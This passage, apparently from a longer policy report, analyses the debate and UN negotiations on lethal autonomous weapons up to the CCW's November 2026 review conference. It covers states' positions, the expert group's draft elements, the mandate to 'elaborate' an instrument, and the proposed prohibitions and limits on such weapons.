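Supporters of a treaty agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that it binds people. Both sides can endorse the statement in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The United States and Russia believe this answers the main worry about autonomous weapons, because a human always remains responsible.

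The supporters' best reply is that the sentence identifies who has the duties but not how much control those duties require. Suppose a commander sends out a drone that attacks anything resembling a military lorry. It might search one square kilometre for ten minutes, or a thousand for two days. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply in both cases, but they do not specify the area or time beyond which the commander no longer knows enough to follow them. The draft's five paragraphs on existing law do not mention human control. A few months earlier, India had asked the chair to put the phrase, if it was kept, among the obligations specific to these weapons.

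The United States can answer that the law is general on purpose. No treaty prescribes how clearly a pilot must see a target before dropping a bomb, yet lawyers have applied "feasible precautions" to aircraft, artillery and cruise missiles. A fixed limit could also be wrong for many situations, since letting a weapon operate for two days may be reckless above a city but harmless in a stretch of ocean with no civilian ships.

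But governments have added specific limits to general rules before, including for mines, which also strike without a person choosing the victim. Humanitarian law already applied to anti-personnel mines when the CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 required those scattered from aircraft or by artillery to be designed to destroy themselves within 30 days, with a backup that disables nearly all the rest within 120 days. The United States, Russia, Israel, India and China have all joined the protocol, so they cannot object in principle to time limits on autonomous weapons and would have to explain why a drone needs none.

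The supporters also dispute the claim that someone always remains responsible. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chairs the expert group, told Reuters that some states want new rules to close what they see as accountability gaps, ThePrint reported. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued to the group in March that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. The American position is correct that the state answers for what its forces do, but it is weaker about individuals, who may have committed no crime if they acted in good faith. The standard of "good faith human judgement and care" would do little to change that.

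### Technology that might spare civilians

All the governments that resist binding rules expect autonomy to make attacks more accurate, as does India. The United States develops the argument furthest. An army that hits what it aims at needs fewer munitions and smaller warheads, so the efficient choice is often also the humane one. Software can warn commanders that civilians are nearby, and munitions can disarm themselves if they find no target. AI can also reduce the need to shoot immediately in self-defence. For example, a robot can wait to see whether an approaching car is a threat, when a frightened soldier may fire. If a treaty blocked a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the one it replaced, more civilians would die.

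Whether a treaty would do this depends on what it prohibited. The ICRC's proposals would still allow most of the weapons that the United States cites as evidence. Hellfire and Javelin missiles normally fly to a target that a person has picked, so they are not autonomous weapons. Software that detects civilians is not a weapon. The Patriot system shoots at aircraft and missiles. The SMArt 155 artillery shell is a better test, because it releases two submunitions that drift down over an area, scan it for armoured vehicles and attack what they find. It meets the broad definition of an autonomous weapon, but the ICRC would still allow it, within limits on area and time, because tanks are military by nature.

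The American warning applies more strongly to a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" without defining it. A government could read that phrase as a ban on the SMArt 155, since nobody approves each vehicle it hits. Negotiators could avoid the problem by stating the limits in the treaty.

There is little evidence that autonomy spares civilians. Governments mostly describe what the technology could do, and the best-known case of large-scale AI targeting is discouraging. In the first months of the Gaza war, an Israeli system called Lavender recommended tens of thousands of people as targets. According to the Lieber Institute, operators often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the attacks. But the case is a problem both for the American standard of "appropriate"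 human judgement and for campaigners who would be satisfied with a human in the loop, because that judgement can shrink to almost nothing under pressure.

Greater accuracy can also come with more attacks, and so with more mistakes overall. If an army makes 100 strikes and 10 per cent hit the wrong target, it makes 10 mistakes. If better software halves the error rate but lets the army strike 300 times, the army makes 15 mistakes.

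### Whether it is too early to define the weapons

Russia considers it premature to discuss prohibitions before states share a "basic language", including a definition of AI. A US State Department spokesman similarly told Breaking Defense (2023) that governments still had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they were discussing. India's proposed scope leaves out uncrewed vehicles, while the ICRC's definition is broad enough to include landmines, so a ban on "autonomous weapons" would cover different weapons under each.

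They have narrowed since then. In November 2024 the expert group provisionally agreed to describe the weapons as systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human user. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that this resembles the Pentagon's definition. The Pentagon has regulated autonomous weapons since 2012, so it has found the idea clear enough to use. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the chair was still adjusting the group's wording in January 2026, adding "functionally" and putting "identify" back in.

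Treaty supporters think negotiations can begin before the definition is finished, because agreeing on definitions is part of negotiating. The ICRC (2026) told the expert group in August that its draft was already a "strong and sufficient basis" for talks on a binding instrument. In den Bosch warned that if states wait long, technology could get ahead of them and they could be "too late". Russia's appeal for patience is particularly hard to accept, because the V2U was already in combat when Russia wrote its 2026 paper.

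### Rivals who ignore the rules

The United States also argues that fixed standards would hold back its forces against adversaries who follow none. Some of those adversaries might sign a treaty and then cheat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that inspectors could tell one Soviet missile from another by measuring neutrons, but that no comparable test exists for AI.

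Supporters can reply that this objection would defeat existing law as well. Russia attacks civilians in Ukraine, yet the United States does not conclude that its own forces should stop distinguishing civilians from soldiers. But giving up a useful weapon might lose a battle, while sparing civilians rarely does. The reply is therefore more convincing for limits that careful commanders would observe anyway, such as a cap on how long a drone may search, than for a ban on a weapon that an army expects to need.

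The Pentagon already restrains itself through its own policy, without any promise from Russia or China. It can relax that policy if a rival gains an advantage. A treaty would make that harder, which is probably a larger part of the American objection than the worry that other countries would cheat.

### National policy and legal reviews

The American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers have to test each weapon in realistic conditions, and lawyers have to review it. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them. Weapons that defend bases and ships under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can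 waive the approvals when the military need is urgent. The directive does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

These rules are more detailed than those most countries have published, and the Pentagon can enforce them through its own chain of command. But they don't restrict other armies, and an administration can change them without asking Congress or any ally. Protections in contracts with AI companies may also depend on them. In early 2026, according to the Lieber Institute, the AI company Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon refused and insisted on "any lawful use". A later agreement with OpenAI referred instead to existing policy requirements for human control. If those requirements weakened, such a contract might offer less protection too.

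The Pentagon wants far more drones and autonomous systems. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted restrictions on buying small drones and let lower-ranking commanders buy them directly. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon was also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. None of these steps changes the directive, and many of the drones will have human pilots. But senior officials now approve autonomous weapons one by one, and they would have many more to review and more pressure to use the waiver.

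Russia, Israel and the United States all recommend legal reviews as a safeguard. Russia likes Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires such reviews, because it does not prescribe how to conduct them or oblige a state to reveal the results, an approach Russia calls "flexible and effective". The same features prevent anyone outside the government concerned from checking the reviews. Article 36 also does not bind Israel, India or the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to draft wording that listed reviews among measures "in addition to" legal obligations, since many states are already legally bound to hold them.

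### Voluntary commitments and their supporters

The main international alternative to a treaty is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023. Its ten measures include training personnel, defining what each system is for and testing it rigorously. By March 2025, 58 states had endorsed it, and the United States was still promoting it that year as a forum for comparing practice. Israel had recently joined, but Russia, China and India have not.

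The declaration came out during the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. More than 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, as Romansky notes. Support fell at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The United States and China were among those that refused, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Russia calls the summits "destructive" because a small group of countries prepares standards there and, in its view, imposes them on everyone else.

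The governments that resist binding rules have no existing voluntary scheme that they all support. They come closest to agreement on guidelines agreed within the CCW, which the United States prefers and Russia, India and Turkey also favour, Le Poidevin reported. All these states already accept the expert group's eleven guiding principles from 2019. New guidelines would add something only if they were more specific, but the United States and Russia have resisted specific language on human control even in a non-binding text.

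Romansky sees more promise in confidence-building measures, such as crisis hotlines and exchanges of data between rivals. These do not require agreement on a definition of autonomous weapons or on how much human control is enough. They could stop a malfunctioning drone from starting a war but would not limit which targets a drone may select.

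## The United Nations negotiations up to November 2026

Only about a dozen governments oppose new binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so any one party can block an agreement. Since 2013 the parties have moved from informal discussions to a mandate to draft an international text. They still have not agreed whether the text will be binding.

### From the first meetings to the 2023 mandate

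In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who monitored unlawful killings for the UN Human Rights Council, urged governments to halt work on weapons that could choose their own targets until countries had agreed on rules. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the CCW asked the chair of their annual meeting that November to convene an informal meeting of experts on the subject, and they held three such meetings between 2014 and 2016. Specialists explained the technology and diplomats compared views, but the meetings had no power to decide anything.

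At their review conference in December 2016, the parties replaced these meetings with the formal expert group that still handles the issue. The group's first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because several states had not paid their contributions, and the group did not meet until November. France and Germany then proposed a non-binding political declaration. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile called for negotiations on a binding treaty. The states that wanted new rules therefore disagreed from the start about whether those rules should be legally binding.

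The group's main achievement in those years was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in November 2019. States agreed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that developers should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them. They also agreed that the CCW is an appropriate forum for the subject. The principles do not prohibit any weapon or specify how much control a person must have over one, which helps explain why every party could accept them.

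At the next review conference, in December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but the parties could agree only to tell the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" over ten days of meetings in 2022. That March, two weeks after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia objected to the group's agenda, and delegations spent the session in informal talks.

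The parties gave the group a more precise task in November 2023. It was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025), and to report to the 2026 review conference. Governments could treat these elements as the first draft of a treaty or as an outline for voluntary guidelines, depending on which they wanted. This ambiguity made agreement possible but postponed the main dispute for three years.

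### The General Assembly's votes

Supporters of new rules have also used the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons there every year since 2023. The table shows the votes in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all 193 member states.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
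| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the elements, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | An advance to negotiations in the CCW on "an instrument" |

The committee's drafts become resolutions of the General Assembly once the plenary adopts them, usually in December, as it did with the first three.

Support for the resolutions has stayed nearly constant while their requests have become more ambitious. The New York consultations in May 2025 brought in governments that do not belong to the CCW. Robert in den Bosch, the expert group's chair, briefed them and welcomed those new to the process (in den Bosch, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The 2025 resolution was the first to mention negotiation, though only as a future possibility (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The United States voted for the 2023 resolution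 but against the 2025 one.

On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the review conference, the committee voted on draft resolution L.37. Løvold quotes the key passage, in which states ask the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" for these weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the draft, and China was among the nine states that abstained.

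A government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could still vote for L.37, because an instrument can be either a set of guidelines or a binding protocol. The 163 votes for the resolution therefore do not all show support for a treaty. About 100 states spoke in favor of binding rules at the review conference. That figure is a better measure of support for a treaty, although the two are not directly comparable because 67 members of the General Assembly are outside the CCW.

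The American vote is harder to interpret because the United States proposed a non-binding instrument six days later. It may have objected to the word "negotiations", or to the General Assembly telling the CCW what to do.

### Three years of drafting

The expert group met for two weeks a year from 2024 to 2026. Delegations argued section by section over the successive drafts that In den Bosch circulated, known as the rolling text. More of them gradually came to see the text as good enough to negotiate from. In September 2025, 42 states announced that they were ready to negotiate from it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported that the number rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during one week in March 2026, partly because a group of African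 states joined the call. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the CCW among the states backing negotiations, just over half of all parties.

The final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Near its end, Turkey congratulated in den Bosch on bringing the work "to the threshold of consensus" and called the elements a "solid basis" for a future mandate, according to a UN transcript. The group reached agreement during the night of 4 September after intense negotiations, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). In den Bosch later presented the report to the committee preparing the review conference and confirmed that the group had adopted it by consensus, as recorded in a UN transcript of his speech.

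States weakened the text to reach that consensus. According to Magnus Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), American and Russian representatives deleted or diluted provisions that had wide support. Løvold reported on the talks throughout the autumn and works for Lex International, a fund that favours a treaty and publishes his newsletter, Spoiler Alert. The Washington Post, which has no such stake in the outcome, also blamed the two countries in September, quoting a person familiar with the talks who called the process "death by a thousand paper cuts". Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, which is consistent with both accounts, although it did not name the delegations.

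The remaining text described the weapons and listed safeguards, without the bans that the ICRC had wanted. It was still the first text of this length on autonomous weapons that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel had all accepted.

### Rival plans for the review conference

The group's mandate ended with its report, so the review conference had to decide what came next. Governments proposed three main plans in October and November.

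Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the quickest result. They proposed that an expert group open to all parties negotiate a protocol in three sessions totalling 25 days in 2027 and present a draft to that year's annual meeting. Their proposal did not specify any prohibitions. The group would have started from the September elements and settled the remaining disagreements during the negotiations, without another round of preliminary discussion.

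On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the conference committee responsible for the subject, circulated a compromise. It kept the aim of a protocol but gave delegations until 2028, with 15 days of talks a year. Five days later he and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who was to preside over the conference, began consulting delegations privately.

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments could easily revise such an instrument as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it immediately without waiting for ratification. Under its plan, the group would have until the end of 2029 to produce a first version and would report to the following review conference in 2031. Most of the figures below come from a detailed article on the American paper and the conference documents,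 *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | Protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal nature | 2028 | 10 a year |

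Stop Killer Robots supported the one-year deadline. Løvold reported that it called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". This position left campaigners little room to welcome a compromise later. Belgium warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW.

### Where EU members stood

The EU is only an observer in the CCW, so it cannot join or block a consensus. Its 27 member states are all parties, and each decides for itself unless they agree on a common position.

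Three of them, Austria, Belgium and Ireland, were among the seven states that wanted a protocol within a year. On 22 October, an Ireland-led coalition of 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate. It included France, Germany and Italy, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a blog post summarising a Guardian report. This was a large change of position for France and Germany, which had proposed only a political declaration in 2017. Britain, no longer an EU member, did not join the statement.

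Not every EU member state had pressed for new law. Poland had co-sponsored the American draft articles, which were based on existing humanitarian law, and the Netherlands provided the expert group's chair, who had to remain acceptable to both sides. But several of the EU's largest countries were now trying to create international rules on lethal force, a subject the AI Act had left to such rules.

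### The dispute over the EU's right to speak

The CCW requires consensus on procedure as well as substance, so a state can stop a meeting by refusing to approve the agenda, without mentioning the meeting's subject.

The 2025 annual meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report. The president, Arthur Kafeero of Uganda, explained that his nomination had depended on this shortened format. The meeting still set the dates of the expert group's sessions and the review conference.

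A year later Russia objected to the role of observers. The EU has taken part in CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. On 12 and 13 November 2026 the parties to two of the existing protocols, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, held their annual meetings. Russia set three conditions for approving the agendas, as described by Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*:

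- observers would speak only in a single slot at the end of the day
- they would speak in a "non-politicised manner"
- if any party complained that an observer had broken these terms, the whole slot would end

Russia accused the EU of abusing its status to politicise the discussion. Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, replied that the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other EU members objected that the conditions would let one delegation take over powers that belonged to the president of the meeting. The United States, Britain and Panama also criticised the conditions. Neither meeting adopted an agenda.

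The conditions would have done little to protect Russia from criticism, since all 27 EU governments could still condemn the war in their own names. They would have hurt campaign groups more, because these groups also attend as observers and have no government to speak for them. The dispute also gave Russia a way to use up the review conference's five days.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the same argument stalled the proceedings on 16 November, the conference's opening day. The parties never resolved it. According to 日本時事新聞, the final document records that they failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, abandoned the opening part of their declaration and could not formally review the convention, which is the purpose of a review conference. The document does not name the states responsible. Delegates still discussed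 autonomous weapons, mostly in closed meetings.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the faster timetable of the seven. That Tuesday, Pakistan said the conference faced "one defining decision" that would determine the convention's credibility.

The decisive meetings were closed, so the fullest account of them comes from Løvold. He writes that by Thursday evening the main parts of Schialer's draft were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Delegations had also qualified the purpose of the text, so that it would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

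On Friday afternoon, with the talks due to end at six that evening, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". The term puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Russia repeatedly taking the floor to object and propose small amendments, while Russian and American delegates huddled around Thöni. One diplomat saw positions converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched".

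Supporters of a treaty then gave way in stages. According to Løvold, they first replaced the framework protocol with an ordinary protocol, then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then gave up that presumption. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer committed anyone to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The conference ended just before five on Saturday 21 November.

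Other reports support the main points. Thöni told the news agency AFP that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The Guardian attributed the collapse to Russian objections, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The evidence for the order of the drafts and the removal of "prohibitions and restrictions" is Løvold's account, which is consistent with the mandate the conference adopted.

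The United States' role on the last night is less clear. Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from both. The United States' working paper shows that it opposed a treaty mandate, but in the detailed account of the final hours, it was Russia that rejected the two o'clock text. Because one objection is enough to block a text under consensus, the United States did not have to reveal whether it would have blocked that text alone.

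Russia's motives are also uncertain. Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Diplomats suspected a bargaining tactic. Whether or not they were right, the other delegations could not test his position without risking the whole agreement, which some considered too dangerous. Frederico Meyer of Brazil, one of the seven states that had asked for a treaty within a year, told Reuters that leaving "with empty hands" would be terrible for the world and for the United Nations.

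### What the adopted mandate requires

The final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, endorses the September elements. It instructs the expert group to use them to draw up, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature". According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them.

The group must consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. Its report, due at the 2028 annual meeting, must also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

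In 2027 the group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and its chair will brief the annual meeting of 10 to 12 November. Another ten days of talks will follow in 2028. Ten days of meetings cost an estimated $348,700. The conference also approved a new full-time post in the convention's small support unit.

The change of verb matters less than the headlines suggested, because the CCW mandate specifies only "an instrument". Opponents of a treaty can therefore take part in the drafting for two years without conceding that the result will bind them. The General Assembly was more specific in 2019 when, at Russia's initiative, it set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which states adopted as a binding treaty in 2024.

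The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which only let the group assemble elements of an instrument. The group must now write the instrument itself. It needed 30 meeting days to agree on the elements and has 20 for the full text, fewer than either the seven states or Schialer had proposed. The United States got the ten meeting days a year it wanted and kept the non-binding option open, but it did not get its five-year timetable.

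The group must adopt its report by consensus, so any state can block the draft. A state can also accept the draft but block the recommendation to make it binding. If both pass, the parties would still have to agree at their 2028 meeting. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually turned "from an aspiration to a requirement", and that this gives great leverage to anyone willing to withhold agreement. The parties last adopted a new protocol in 2003.

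The argument for consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations, and 日本時事新聞 argues that this is in Japan's interest because its neighbours include Russia, China and North Korea. But the September and November talks give little reason to think that the main military powers will accept any worthwhile agreement.

### Reactions to the outcome

Switzerland, whose ambassador had presided, was the most positive. Its foreign ministry's press release, reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), welcomed "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". Thöni expected the next two years to clarify which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which states can regulate. The conference had just removed this division between prohibitions and restrictions from the text, so he evidently believed that the group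 could still discuss it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument, but described the overwhelming support for negotiations as a strong signal. Its disappointment is compatible with Switzerland's approval, because Switzerland was comparing the new mandate with the old one, while the ICRC was comparing it with what most states had asked for.

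Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to a treaty, and Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing". Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to look outside the CCW. A week earlier, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway to prepare a parallel process.

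António Guterres had wanted much more by this date. In 2023, he and Spoljaric called for a ban by 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). Guterres leaves office on 31 December, two months before the expert group starts work on the new text.

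## What the draft rules would prohibit and restrict

The expert group will resume work in March 2027 from the elements it adopted on 4 September 2026 in report CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. They follow a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Governments disagree about which weapons belong in each tier, but the approach has wide support. On 3 September Switzerland said it would judge the draft partly by whether it kept "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". The United States thought the draft did this well, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript.

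The prohibitions in a two-tier text may cover only weapons that are already unlawful. In that case, armies would not have to give up any weapon they can lawfully use now, and any new limits would have to come from the text's restrictions.

### The weapons the ICRC would ban

In August, the ICRC's Laurent Gisel told reporters that bans were essential for unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, which he called "the most unacceptable", Al-Monitor reported.

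A weapon is unpredictable in this sense if its operators cannot adequately anticipate the effects of its force. The cause may be its software or its surroundings. The ICRC (2026) is most concerned about non-deterministic AI, which can respond differently to the same input. A change of surroundings can also cause errors. For example, a drone that reliably finds tanks on open steppe might mistake farm machinery for tanks when it operates near a village.

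Paragraph 32 of the June 2026 version of the rolling text addressed this danger by prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon when its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Using the same drone could therefore be lawful on the steppe but unlawful near the village. The ICRC supported the paragraph as a practical application of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

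The June draft had no ban on weapons that target people. In its August working paper, the ICRC proposed a paragraph barring states from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people, such as a drone that searches for body heat. Because the ban would apply to weapons "designed or used" in this way, an ordinary attack drone would become illegal to use once its operator loaded a profile for soldiers.

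The wording about triggers closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the CCW's mines protocol. The new ban would arguably also cover a mine that explodes when someone steps on it. The United States, Russia, China and India have not joined the treaty that bans such mines, so they would probably ask for an exception.

The ICRC's wording classifies a weapon by what its sensor is meant to detect. A shell that searches for tanks is therefore not an anti-personnel weapon, although it will usually kill the crew. This test is easier to apply than the European Defence Fund's bar on "strikes against humans", which leaves unclear whether a weapon may attack an occupied tank. But the ICRC's wording may not cover a drone programmed to attack motorcycles, which will nearly always kill a rider. Russian soldiers in Ukraine often ride motorcycles into an assault.

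The ICRC also fears that these weapons would violate the rule against giving "no quarter", which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A machine that cannot recognise surrender could have that effect even if nobody ordered it. The ICRC has not dropped the proposal since the review conference. On 3 December its law blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which says the need to revisit the ban is urgent.

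### The limits on other weapons

The June draft put most of its restrictions in paragraph 36, on human judgement and control. Bonnie Docherty listed them for the expert group on 1 September in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026):

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess legal duties and ethical considerations
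- limits on scale, type of target, time, area and number of engagements
- an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The ICRC would keep all of these and add that commanders may use autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. An army could still attack a bridge or building that enemy troops were using, but a person would have to choose the target. The rule would also close most of the motorcycle gap, because a motorcycle is not military by nature. It would also have prohibited the Zaporizhzhia strike as Ukrainian experts described it, in which drones apparently picked out storage tanks at a petrol station.

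The December 2025 CCW GGE on LAWS draft by Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, included a looser version of this limit. It would have kept the weapons within "a defined perimeter" and restricted their targets to "military objects", which could include a bridge on the day an army crosses it. Even this looser limit had been dropped by the following summer.

The limits on time and area contain no numbers, unlike the CCW's rules on scattered mines, which set periods in days. A navy could release a weapon to patrol 10,000 square kilometres of sea for a month and truthfully report that it had limited both. The same measure also requires those responsible to be able to anticipate and control the effects, and the limits would have to be tight enough to make that possible. A commander and an investigator could easily disagree about whether they were.

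The rule on supervision is similarly flexible. Under the December draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy or disable itself. An army could therefore send a drone into a jammed area, where no one could communicate with it, as long as it switched itself off after 20 minutes. Since 2021, the ICRC has asked that people supervise these weapons and be able to intervene, which would make such a mission much harder to justify.

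### What changed between June and September

In den Bosch put the June rolling text into a draft report on 7 July, according to a United Nations transcript of the final session's opening day. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch were therefore commenting on the June wording. In den Bosch suggested alternatives on 11 August and circulated a revised draft on 3 September. The delegations changed it again before adopting it the following night.

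The section on existing law changed least. In den Bosch removed a reference to technology from the paragraph that applies humanitarian law to all weapons, because some rules concern only particular weapons. The removal probably makes no practical difference.

The June draft prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully, uses whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, and attacks on civilians. Existing law already forbids all of these. The adopted report still contains prohibitions, but the ICRC complained afterwards that it banned neither unpredictable weapons nor those that target people, so the ICRC evidently does not count whatever remains of paragraph 32 as such a ban.

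The draft no longer includes a paragraph on making and transferring weapons. In the December version, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, though they could have kept a few for training and for developing countermeasures. On 3 September, In den Bosch explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia, which lost a war in 2020 to an enemy equipped with imported drones, asked for the text to address transfers and weapons that end up with the wrong user.

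The paragraph would have covered only weapons that are unlawful to use, so it would have stopped few exports. But it would have given governments a reason to examine a weapon before selling it. Without the paragraph, the text does much less to address the spread of these weapons.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text also lost its references to design and development, to ethics, and to international law beyond the law of war during the final week. Docherty had valued the wording "applicable international law, in particular IHL" because it left room for human rights law. When in den Bosch summarised the adopted report a week later, he referred to "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations transcript. A text limited to armed conflict offers little protection against police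 or border guards who use the same weapon in peacetime.

The June draft also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In den Bosch tried to keep these terms by clarifying them on 3 September, although some delegations objected that they have no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. His summary omits the terms and instead bases the safeguards on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

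The loss of traceability is probably the most serious one for anyone investigating a mistake. If a traceable drone destroys a bus, investigators can reconstruct what its sensors detected and when its software chose the bus as a target. Without traceability, an army could understand from tests how the drone generally behaves but have no record of why it chose the bus.

The June draft also covered the whole life of a weapon, including legal reviews, training, measures against bias and tests in realistic and varied conditions. Stop Killer Robots had wanted these to become the basis for binding rules. In den Bosch instead reworded them to allow for states' different obligations. He did the same with the accountability measures near the end of the text, and cut one paragraph there to what he called its essence so that it would not interfere "in internal matters". The December version of that section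 had required each state to have effective ways of investigating and reporting possible violations.

Supporters of a treaty still thought the result was usable. Human Rights Watch called it "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations", and Belgium had said of the 3 September draft that "the only way to build from here is up".

### Control and human judgement

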